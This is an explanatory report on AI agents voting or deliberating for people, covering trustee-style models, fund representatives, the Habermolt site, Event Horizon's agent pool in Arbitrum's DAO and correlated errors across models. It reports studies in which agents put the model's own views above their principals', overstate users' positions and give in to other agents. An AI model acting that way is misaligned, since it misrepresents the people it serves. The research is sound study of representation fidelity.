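| Proposal | Copies in favour | Trustees in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Provide universal healthcare | 65% | 99% |
| Provide a pension for everyone over 65 | 72% | Nearly 100% |
| Eat less meat to help the environment | 65% | 96% |
| Increase immigration | 59% | 92% |
| Restrict carbon emissions (experts largely agree) | 75% | Nearly 100% |

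Fulay and colleagues also asked each model whether it would support each proposal, without giving it a voter to represent. These default answers leaned liberal on the contested issues. For all four models, trustees agreed with the model's default 10 to 20 percentage points more often than copies did. On the five issues where experts agree, trustees generally moved toward the expert position, by 17 points for Claude Sonnet but only 4 for Claude Haiku. GPT-4o mini's trustees moved away from it.

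The models' defaults matched the expert position in 39 of 40 cases, so drift toward the default alone would make trustees look wiser on settled questions and more biased on open ones. Distinguishing this drift from better judgment would require issues on which a model's default contradicts the experts.

The trustees were also sensitive to wording. GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food every time, but when the proposal was to ban it, the model voted for the ban 97 percent of the time. It also voted both to keep tariffs low and to raise them, while Claude Sonnet was consistent on tariffs. Such errors resemble the unison delegate's, because rewording one proposal can reverse almost everyone's vote at once.

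### Why one trustee pulls different principals together

The shift varied widely between groups. On contested issues, the votes that models predicted for Republicans matched the model's default 19 percent of the time, rising to 62 percent when the model acted as a trustee. The figure rose only from 78 to 81 percent for independents, and fell from 92 to 86 percent for Democrats. It rose from 54 to 76 percent for people earning under $50,000, and from 73 to 78 percent for those earning over $100,000.

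A copy's vote depends mainly on things that differ between principals, such as their party and stated views. A trustee's vote also depends on the model's estimate of what the policy would do, much of which is the same for every principal. If the model overrates the benefits of a pension, it raises the pension's score for conservatives and liberals alike. Votes cast for nearly undecided principals switch first, but a strong enough estimate outweighs almost any personal difference.

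If 10,000 principals had the same party mix as the 100 biographies (39 percent Democrats, 36 percent Republicans and 25 percent independents), copies would cast about 6,220 votes for the side the model favours, and trustees about 7,610. Using trustees instead of copies would move the margin by nearly 2,800 votes, more than the tilted delegate did. The trustees have served their principals well if the principals would endorse the change after reflection. Otherwise the changed votes are correlated errors, and most of them affect principals from one party.

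The experiment used fictional voters whose biographies were generated by GPT-4o, so the researchers could compare trustees only with a model's prediction of each person's vote, and no real person could say whether the trustee had judged well. The models also date from 2024. The size of the drift may therefore differ for real principals or newer models, though its cause would apply to any trustee that supplies its own view of the policy.

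### A representative for every fund investor

In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay and colleagues propose an AI representative for each investor in a fund, as an alternative to choosing from a menu of policies. It would learn the investor's views from multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and predict how likely the investor is to support each proposal. It would also explain its votes, so that the investor could correct it. The fund would then estimate its investors' total support as

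Σ vᵢ × πᵢ,

where vᵢ is investor i's share of the fund's money and πᵢ is the predicted probability that investor i supports the proposal.

Suppose three investors own 48, 32 and 20 percent of a fund, and their predicted probabilities of voting "yes" are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Total support is 0.384 + 0.096 + 0.04, or 52 percent. If the fund first rounded each prediction to a "yes" or "no", which the proposal also allows, support would be 48 percent.

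Without rounding, the fund has 52 percent in favour and 48 percent against. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether it should split its votes in those proportions or cast them all with the majority. Suppose the fund has 10 million votes and the company's other shareholders have cast 44 million for the proposal and 46 million against.

| Rule | Fund's votes for | Fund's votes against | Total for | Result |
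|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5.2 million | 4.8 million | 49.2 million | Fails |
| Majority | 10 million | 0 | 54 million | Passes |

The minority's 4.8 million votes help defeat the proposal under the proportional rule, but the fund casts them in favour of it under the majority rule. A fund might still prefer the majority rule, because splitting its votes almost evenly gives it little influence over the company.

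The majority rule is also far more sensitive to correlated error. If true support were 49 percent and the representatives overstated it by 3 points, the proportional rule would miscast a net 300,000 votes, while the majority rule would cast all 10 million for the wrong side.

Investors might also learn to exaggerate. If the fund adds up probabilities, someone who mildly favours a proposal can gain influence by pretending to be certain. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to study how people strategically reveal their preferences to an AI proxy.

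Nobody has yet tested the proposal with a real fund. Its fidelity would depend on how much investors were willing to tell their representatives, and few have so far even picked a policy from a menu. For investors who said little, the model would have to guess from background details, which is when its own assumptions have the most influence.

### Voting as people would if they were better informed

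Fulay and colleagues hope the representatives could eventually vote as investors would if they had time to study each proposal. This goal makes sense because a representative that faithfully copies a hasty opinion also copies its mistakes. An investor who likes a proposal's title might oppose it after reading what it would cost. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea in 2004, "extrapolated volition", under which an AI system would act on the choices people would make if they were better informed and more rational.

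Deliberative polls give some idea of what better-informed people choose. Organisers survey a sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings and time to discuss, then survey them again. In South Korea in 2017, a panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after the briefings and 59.2 percent after three days of discussion. A trustee that raises support for healthcare from 65 to 99 percent makes a much larger change, though a small change in a total can hide individuals moving in both directions.

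Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce the Korean poll with AI agents based on 498 real survey respondents. They used six models, including two from the GPT-6 family. Before any briefing, the share of agents in favour of resuming ranged from 29 to 89 percent across the six models. After the agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, support fell in five of the models, by up to 28 points, whereas the real panel's support had risen slightly.

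In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) ran a similar test using America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters. They gave the models the briefing materials and 13 facts about each participant. The table shows the average change in hostility toward the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Who read the briefings | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
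| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. These unrelated articles changed the models' answers more than balanced briefings and discussion changed people's answers. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, which are closer to ballot questions, but its answers moved in the wrong direction on 12 of the 47.

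Neither comparison is exact, because the human participants also talked to one another and questioned experts. Even so, both are evidence against trusting a model's forecast of an informed vote.

Trustees are also harder to hold accountable than copies. A principal can recognise a copy's mistake by comparing the vote with their own view, but when a trustee disagrees with them, they can't easily tell whether it has made a mistake or a better judgement. Fulay and colleagues suggest showing investors the conclusion and letting them decide whether to accept it, which makes the system an adviser. Gudiño-Rosero similarly argues that AI versions of citizens and politicians should mainly support people's decisions, not replace them.

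A fund or city that still wanted a trustee could test it against people who had become informed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses four large US deliberative polls as a standard for judging how language models change their users' views. A fund could brief a sample of its investors and compare their votes with the trustee's. A proposal for "investor assemblies" of about 150 randomly chosen shareholders would provide this kind of evidence, though a fund that convened one might follow its advice instead of using a trustee.

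### Habermolt: sending an agent to deliberate

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory. It looks through the open topics on a schedule the user sets and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a statement that the group could agree on, and ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, picks the winner. Users can change anything their agents have written, and the site then recalculates the result.

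By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, using a score that is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. They didn't measure fidelity directly, which would have meant asking users for their own opinions and comparing them with the agents'. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745 on average, and those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

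The interviewed group supplied only 33 opinions, and people willing to be interviewed may have more distinctive views. But agents with longer memories didn't give more distinctive opinions, and agents that users ran on their own systems gave opinions just as similar as those from the site's agents. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic replaces the information the agent has about its user. The agents probably aren't imitating each other, because the site's agents write their opinions from the user's profile without reading anyone else's opinions.

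Users could have corrected this, but only 8 of the 91 whose agents the site hosted ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the low number doesn't establish that, since users who never checked their agent's opinions wouldn't have revised them either. Those who made corrections often found that the agent had overstated their views. One, for example, changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted the agent to mention a second position or use plainer language. Correcting the agent's memory affected its future opinions but not those it had already submitted in other deliberations.

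The winning statements tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine others, using two language models as judges. The site's statements did best at representing the agents' views, but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A score of 2 means a statement names a kind of action without saying who would carry it out. The judges worked from the agents' profiles and opinions, so the result doesn't show that users themselves would have endorsed the statements.

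An interview can also distort the views it is meant to record. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys reflect on the project and give the example of banning social media for under-15s. A parent will lean toward a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. If every agent opens with the same question, all the users' recorded views tilt in the same direction before deliberation begins.

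### Whether agents conform to one another

Agents that can read each other's views might also copy them. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model from the physics of magnets to show how a small shared bias could then grow. Let m be the group's average position, from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour). Each round,

new m = tanh(K × m + b),

where K is the strength of conformity relative to the randomness in the agents' answers, b is their shared bias on the same scale, and tanh is a curve that keeps the result between −1 and +1.

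Suppose the agents lean slightly in favour (b = 0.05). If they ignore one another (K = 0), about 52.5 percent end up in favour. That rises to about 55 percent when their influence on one another is K = 0.5, and to about 94 percent when K = 1.5. The share rises sharply once K passes 1, though more gradually in small groups. Okawa found this pattern in practice when ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano chose investments together. When their answers had little randomness, a modest preference for American stocks became a strong consensus within one or two rounds. Mixing different kinds of agents made this less likely.

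Measuring conformity requires knowing how often agents change their answers without seeing anyone else's. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents difficult multiple-choice questions on which they disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, the agents changed 37 percent of their answers. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29 percent changed to another agent's answer once the agent could see the others' choices. The agents did conform, but counting every changed answer as conformity would have overstated how much.

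Agents differ widely in how readily they give in to other agents. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had three scripted agents give the same wrong answer to a factual question that the tested agent had already answered correctly. Llama 3.1 gave in 90 percent of the time, while Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, gave in only 8 percent of the time. When the researchers hid Qwen's earlier answer from it, its rate rose to 89 percent. After agents gave in, signals inside the models often still matched their original reasoning, so an apparent consensus can overstate how far agents agree.

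Political opinions seem to work differently from facts. In Jang and colleagues' study, between 35 and 50 percent of agents switched sides during three rounds of debate on Korean policy questions. But in five of the six models, the final split was about the same when the agents couldn't see one another's contributions. Agents were also less likely to accept an argument from another participant than one with no named source. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), agents likewise mostly stuck to the views of the characters they were playing.

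Agents that don't copy each other can still converge on the same outcome. On six of seven questions, Jang and colleagues' groups finished with similar majorities whether the agents all started on one side, all started on the other, or were split evenly. In the reactor debate, all six models ended with majorities for halting construction (31 to 49 percent favoured resuming it), whereas the real panel recommended resuming. Such convergence is worse for a principal than ordinary conformity, because the result hardly depends on the views the agents started with.

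Repeating the principal's position helps an agent stick to it. When Jang and colleagues had each agent restate its starting position, far fewer switched sides. In the reactor debate, telling agents how the real respondents had answered and having them restate those answers brought support for resuming to between 51 and 54 percent in five of the six models, closer to the panel's 59 percent. But an agent that only holds on to its original instructions is just copying its principal, who gains nothing from the debate.

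## AI delegates in blockchain organisations

Habermolt's agents could rank statements for their users, but no organisation had to act on the rankings. AI agents can cast votes that count in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a blockchain-based body whose token holders vote on proposals. These votes are usually public, so anyone can see how an AI delegate voted, how much voting power it used and how close the result was, but there is no record of what its principals wanted.

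### How a DAO votes

A DAO writes its rules into smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and usually gives members votes in proportion to the tokens they hold. For this reason, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls the system inherently plutocratic. Holders can also delegate their votes to another blockchain address while keeping their tokens. The address can belong to a person, a firm or a program, so an AI system can become a delegate if it controls an address and a holder assigns votes to it.

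Few token holders vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research by Cong and colleagues in which participation averaged 6.3 percent and the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2 percent of voting power. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that in many DAOs a few delegates now hold much of the power, although delegation was meant to reduce these problems. AI agents could raise turnout by making voting almost effortless, or concentrate power further if a few agents attract most delegations. According to *Toward Web 4.0*, no DAO limits the share of votes that AI agents may cast.

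### Event Horizon's pool on Arbitrum

Arbitrum is a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and members of its DAO vote with a token called ARB. In 2024 Event Horizon, a project that runs shared voting pools, asked the DAO to delegate 7 million ARB from its treasury to a pool open to the public. A holder with 500 dollars of ARB had no practical reason to vote, but might vote if they had a share of the 7 million. The DAO agreed that September to delegate the tokens for one year. It still owned the tokens, but the principals were the people who signed up to the pool.

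By December, Event Horizon (2024) had issued 610 passes to vote in the pool, but only about 18 people voted on each proposal. The organisation suggested that 500 AI agents following their owners' wishes, even imperfectly, might represent the community better than 20 people voting by hand. Event Horizon's *The mission*, written about six months into the delegation, reports that the number of voters rose from 10 to 150 within two weeks of the switch to agents.

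To create an agent, a user obtains a free pass and answers a few questions, which takes less than two minutes. The user can later ask the agent to remember further preferences. Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* describes what happens when a DAO posts a proposal:

1. Event Horizon copies the proposal to its own voting page and runs every agent.
2. Each agent reads its user's profile and stored memories, the proposal, and supporting material such as forum discussions.
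3. It votes for, against or abstain, and gives a reason. Users can preview the vote and step in.
4. The copy closes 24 hours before the real ballot. Event Horizon then casts the whole pool's votes for whichever option won.

Every agent runs on the same model and searches the same documents, so the agents differ only in their profiles and memories. A two-minute questionnaire gives an agent little information about its principal. Even Peng and colleagues' digital twins, which had each person's answers to 500 questions, reflected the differences between people only weakly. Event Horizon asked whether the DAO would prefer 10 people voting by hand or 10,000 agents voting with 90 percent accuracy, but the 90 percent figure was hypothetical.

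The agents didn't always vote alike. Goverland (2025), a site that displays DAO votes, recorded 339 agents for and 25 against reconfirming a member of the council that oversees Arbitrum's gaming fund. But on the council's pay, Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV Council Compensation* shows 229 for, 123 against and 32 abstaining. In the council election, Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) shows 385 agents spreading their votes over six candidates, with 152 for the leader. Agents that share a model can evidently still disagree. It is unknown whether they disagreed where their users did, because a split can also come from randomness in the model's answers.

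The winner-take-all rule limits fidelity even if every agent represents its principal perfectly. In the pay vote, 229 agents' support decided the vote of the whole pool, so the votes of the other 155, or 40 percent, counted towards a position they hadn't taken. The rule also magnifies correlated error, as the majority rule does in the example of a fund with AI representatives. If a flaw in the shared model had moved 54 of the 229 supporters to the other side, the pool would have voted against, by 177 to 175. With 7 million ARB in the pool, that would have shifted the margin by 14 million votes.

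### Why the DAO took most of the votes back

In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research group that is itself an Arbitrum delegate, proposed cutting the voting power delegated to Event Horizon's pool. It noted that the pool was the DAO's 19th-largest delegate and that the DAO had approved a pool of human voters, not AI agents. In the forum thread, Sinkas's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, one delegate group also asked who controlled the pool's 187 agents, given that barely 18 people had voted in December.

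The worry was reasonable, because Event Horizon had recently suffered a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. An attacker whose fake accounts outnumbered the genuine agents could direct the whole pool of 7 million votes. With 150 genuine agents, 151 fake accounts would always have been enough, and fewer would have worked when the genuine agents disagreed. Event Horizon responded by blocking VPNs and limiting how many agents could come from one location.

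The DAO voted to cut the pool to 100,000 ARB, and Sinkas reported that the other 6.9 million was going back to the treasury. The pool had supported the cut, with 189 of its 218 votes in favour. Event Horizon's founder had also publicly supported it, so the agents may have been reflecting their users' views, the founder's views or the arguments on the forum.

Delegates argued that the pool could swing a close vote, but they didn't cite a case where it had. Event Horizon had offered to have the pool abstain from contentious votes that it was likely to decide. This would have protected the DAO, but it would have kept the principals' votes from counting when they were most likely to affect the outcome.

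Abstaining can also decide a vote. Under the rules for the two council votes above, "for" and "abstain" votes both counted toward the quorum, but "against" votes didn't. Suppose the quorum is 150 million and other holders cast 145 million votes for a proposal and 100 million against. If a pool with 7 million votes opposes the proposal, the proposal misses the quorum and fails. If the pool abstains, the quorum count reaches 152 million and the proposal passes.

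The agents seem to have since stopped voting. Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026) shows that Event Horizon's copy of an April 2026 proposal received no votes, four months after 385 agents had voted in the council election. One proposal without votes doesn't prove that the service has closed. Besides Arbitrum, Event Horizon listed Optimism, Uniswap, Compound and three other DAOs among those it served, so a fault in its model could have affected all seven.

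### Plans at NEAR and Ethereum

NEAR, another blockchain, has a governance body called House of Stake, whose members lock up NEAR tokens in return for voting power. According to House of Stake, one of its working groups was studying an assistant that would summarise proposals, recommend votes, delegate a user's voting power and possibly vote on its own. House of Stake also announced a joint research project with Stanford OpenLab on how AI might affect DAO governance. Because these were plans and research, they provide no evidence yet on fidelity. For its first season in 2026, House of Stake made voting power the only difference between delegates. An AI delegate competing on those terms would have to persuade token holders one by one, whereas Event Horizon got 7 million votes in a single decision.

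In February 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested that people use personal AI agents, or "AI stewards", to vote for them in DAOs. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, by the rival project BeTrueCore, describes agents trained on each user's past actions. These records could give an agent much more information than a two-minute questionnaire. But most token holders have rarely voted, so their history may contain few decisions like those on the ballot. Personal agents would also remove the winner-take-all step, because each would cast its own user's votes. If most users chose the same model, however, their agents' errors would still be correlated.

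### An agent that agrees with the winners

In the largest test of an AI voter on DAO proposals, the agent acted as a trustee for the DAO as a whole rather than a delegate for any member. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Arbitrum, Uniswap and Aave. The agent used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. It collected the proposal, the forum discussion, the voting so far and the results of similar proposals, then chose the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth.

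The agent's choice matched the final result on 92.5 percent of proposals, while the average human voter chose the winning option 76.6 percent of the time. On the same ballots, the agent must therefore vote differently from a person with that average record at least 15.9 percent of the time. This suggests that the agent could not stand in for an average voter, contrary to what Capponi and colleagues conclude.

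Most ballots were also very easy to predict. The winning option received 94 percent of the voting power on average, and at least 99 percent on half of the proposals. The researchers tested the agent separately on the 156 proposals where the winning option received at most 60 percent.

| Proposals | Number | Agent matched the result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,383 | 92.5% |
| Winner had over 60% of voting power | 3,227 | About 94% |
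| Winner had 60% or less | 156 | 54.2% |

The agent was thus only slightly better than a coin toss on the contested proposals, where a delegate's vote could decide the outcome. Its advantage over human voters also depends on how their results are averaged. In another of the study's comparisons, the agent scored 91.2 percent and human voters 90.8 percent.

Token weighting makes the winning option an even worse measure of what the principals want. If one holder with 5,100 tokens supports a proposal and 49 holders with 100 tokens each oppose it, the proposal passes by 5,100 to 4,900. A delegate that voted for it on behalf of all 50 would match the result but misrepresent 49 of its principals. On the contested proposals, the agent's choice matched 67 percent of voters but only 45 percent of voting power, so it was closer to the typical voter than to the large holders, which a comparison with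 the winning option does not show.

Capponi and colleagues also used token prices to assess the agent's choices. On yes-or-no proposals, the token's price rose after 46 to 52 percent of the agent's choices and 46 to 48 percent of the DAOs' actual decisions. These results are no evidence that the agent or the DAOs were good at picking proposals that add value.

### How much follows the proposer

The lopsided results may not mean that DAO members agree. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, studied 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot, the leading website for DAO votes, from October 2020 to November 2023. They estimated how much more voting power an option received than an otherwise similar option in the same DAO when it was listed first, when it meant approving the proposal, and when the proposal's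 author had voted for it.

| Feature of the option | Extra share of voting power |
|---|---|
| The author voted for it | 58.8 points |
| It approves the proposal | 27.1 points |
| It is first in the list rather than second | 7.7 points |

Proposal authors often hold many tokens, which explains part of their advantage. In proposals where both the author and others had voted, the advantage fell from 45.6 points to 29.7 when the researchers removed the author's own votes, so about two thirds of it came from other voters. The advantage was 42.4 points when the author's choice was listed first and 17.6 when it wasn't, and the author decides the order. It was only 27 to 33 points in the largest financial DAOs, where more is at stake, which fits the idea that voters defer to the author when research isn't worth their time.

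On ballots with at least ten voters, proposal authors cast the first vote 54 percent of the time, and typically nobody else had used any voting power when they voted, so they were usually not joining a side already ahead in the count. Authors could still have learned from forum discussions which option was popular, and weak proposals often fail there before reaching a vote. Balietti and colleagues therefore present all three biases as associations, not as proof that the features changed anyone's vote.

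The data mainly describe people because they end before Event Horizon introduced its agents. AI delegates face the same ballot. In Zurich, the order of a list affected the models' choices, and in Hall's trial, a proposer's wording could reverse an agent's recommendation.

### Visible running totals

By default, Snapshot shows each vote and the running total while voting is open. This makes herding easier than it is among funds, which usually have to guess at one another's votes. Suppose each voter's research is equally likely to be right. If the first two vote "for", a third whose research favours "against" has two signals for and one against, and may sensibly vote "for" as well. The fourth voter then learns nothing from the third vote, but sees three in favour. Later voters can do the same, and a large majority may rest on the research of two voters.

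Balietti and colleagues cite a study by Yaish and others in which late voters were more likely to support the leading option. People who wait may have different views from those who vote early, so this alone doesn't prove herding.

Capponi and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how one AI agent responds to discussion and running vote totals. They ran the agent without either, as if voting had just opened, and again with both, as if voting was about to close. It changed its choice on 134 proposals, about 4 percent, and its agreement with the final result rose from 91.7 to 92.5 percent, a net gain of about 26 proposals. The agent was clearly not just copying the leading option, but its agreement had little room to rise on such lopsided ballots, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the totals from that of the discussion.

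A DAO can hide vote totals with Shutter, a Snapshot add-on that encrypts votes until the poll closes. This stops later voters from reacting to earlier votes, including the proposal author's. Balietti and colleagues suggest hiding totals where herding is a concern, but they found the evidence on such tools too weak to show how much it would change. Agents that share a model would still make the same errors, because they would still read the same proposal and forum.

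Hiding the vote totals would also have disabled Event Horizon's proposed safeguard, which was for the pool to abstain when it was about to decide a vote, because the pool would need to see how close the vote was. The pool's own ballot would have to be secret too. Event Horizon's agents finished voting a day before the DAO did, so if their count was visible, everyone else could see which way 7 million votes were about to go.

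Keeping votes secret after voting closes is harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that ordinary private voting methods can expose individual votes when votes are weighted by token holdings. If three voters hold 1, 20 and 300 tokens and the published result is 301 to 20, anyone who can look up their balances can work out how each voted.

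## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Every agent in Event Horizon's pool ran on the same model, so one flaw could affect all of them. An organisation could reduce that risk by letting its members choose among several AI systems, so that the others can outvote one that fails. This gives more protection if the systems fail on different ballots.

### Three systems instead of one

Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 principals support a proposal. Three AI systems each serve a third of the principals, with supporters and opponents spread evenly among them. Like the unison delegate, each system casts every vote as its principals want on nine ballots out of ten and reverses every vote on the other.

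| Systems that fail | Votes counted "for" | Chance, if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 72.9% |
| One | 5,067 | 24.3% |
| Two | 4,933 | 2.7% |
| Three | 4,800 | 0.1% |

If each of three AI systems votes wrongly on 10 percent of ballots, a proposal their principals support is defeated only when at least two systems fail. If their errors are independent, the result is wrong on 2.8 percent of ballots. If the systems always fail together, it is wrong on 10 percent, the same as with a single system. Fidelity is 90 percent in both cases.

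Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that on a share r of ballots the three systems succeed or fail together, and on the rest they fail independently. The correlation between any two systems' failures is then r, and the result is wrong with probability

0.10 × r + 0.028 × (1 − r).

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models. That correlation would make the result wrong on 5.6 percent of ballots. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

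The benefit also disappears if one system serves most principals. If the three systems serve 60, 20 and 20 percent of principals, the result is wrong whenever the largest one fails, which is 10 percent of the time even if the failures are independent.

Using several systems can't remove a bias they all share. If each overstates support by 3 percentage points, so does their combined result. Qi and colleagues prove that averaging several models' predicted vote shares never gives a larger error than the worst model's, but the average isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than the best model's prediction.

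### How to measure shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. If each is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 82 percent: both are right on 81 percent and both are wrong on 1 percent. A measure called error consistency removes this expected agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

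If the two models agree on 90 percent of questions, κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, and both are wrong on 5 percent of questions instead of 1 percent. An 8-point increase in agreement therefore means five times as many joint failures.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts κ to multiple-choice questions. This version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice. A score of 0 means two models are as similar as independent models with the same accuracies would be.

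A simpler measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. With four options, two models that guess at random among the wrong answers match a third of the time. This measure doesn't work for yes-or-no ballots, where two wrong votes are always the same. For those, researchers need to know how often the models are wrong at the same time, which κ measures.

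### Errors on questions with right answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the simpler measure to two public collections of test results, one from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, and one from Helm, a Stanford project that compares models.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
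|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well the résumé matched the job in 1,800 pairings, and rated 450 of the pairings themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

Models from the same company were more alike, but only by 7 points in the Hugging Face data and 2 points in Helm, so choosing systems from different companies removes only a small part of the correlation. Sharing a basic design added 8 points in the Hugging Face data. Accuracy mattered more in Helm, where two models of average accuracy gave the same answer on 60 percent of the questions both got wrong, and two models one standard deviation above average did so on about 74 percent. One Google model and one from the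 company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of this pattern, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

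Better models make more similar errors, but they also make fewer, so the result needn't be worse. A majority vote among three systems that each fail independently on 10 percent of ballots is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for three systems that always fail together but on only 2 percent of ballots. In Kim and colleagues' simulated labour market, firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest models from different companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random.

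Combining models has a similar limit. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of five models answered test questions by choosing their most common answer. The groups got 78 percent right, compared with 66 percent for their average member and 85 percent for their best. Choosing members for their diversity added only about one percentage point to the gain over the average member. For questions with right answers, it was better to find the best model than to poll several. This is harder when a vote adds up preferences, because the model that best represents one group of principals may not be the best for another.

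Averaging models' answers can also do almost nothing to reduce error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Averaging their answers left the typical bias practically unchanged. If their errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced it by a factor of nearly four. Models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families.

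People share errors too. Miller's students converged on attractive wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier work on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

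### Similar answers to open questions

Questions without a right answer more closely resemble the decisions a delegate makes when its principals' preferences matter. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a product description. The average similarity in meaning between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, where identical texts score 1. Two models from different companies used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

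*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. But there was no comparison with people's answers, and changing the instructions alone made the models' answers more varied.

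How similarly two delegates write is also weak evidence of whether they vote alike. They can describe a proposal in nearly the same words and vote differently, or give different arguments for the same vote.

### Political and moral questions

In the test closest to a real ballot, Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and had them vote yes or no. None of the models represented a particular citizen, so the votes show the models' default positions. Eight models answered often enough to compare.

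OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with the electorate's decision on 47 of the 48 referendums, and xAI's Grok 4.20 on 29. The two models must therefore have voted differently on 18 to 20 of them, or about 40 percent. GPT-5.4's score may partly reflect knowledge of the results, since most were public long before the test.

Two other models, Grok and Mistral's, both tended to vote no. Grok voted no on 45 referendums and Mistral's model on 40, so both voted no on at least 37. They did this about as often on progressive proposals as on conservative ones, which suggests an aversion to change rather than a political leaning. Splitting a referendum's voters between these two models would do little to protect against that tendency, even though the models come from different developers.

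The models looked much more alike on a questionnaire of policy opinions than in their referendum votes. On the questionnaire, leading models from 19 families agreed with each other 92.3 percent of the time by Barmettler's score, compared with 88.6 percent for Swiss politicians from the same party. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it would vote in the referendums, so tests of general opinions may overstate how similarly delegates would vote.

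In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write essays, speeches and other texts on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's 2026 election. Another AI model scored how far each text supported the proposal, from −2 to 2, and a planned check by people was incomplete. Five models were similar, with average correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 with the others, but Grok was a clear exception at 0.63. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored 1.22 and the others averaged −0.03.

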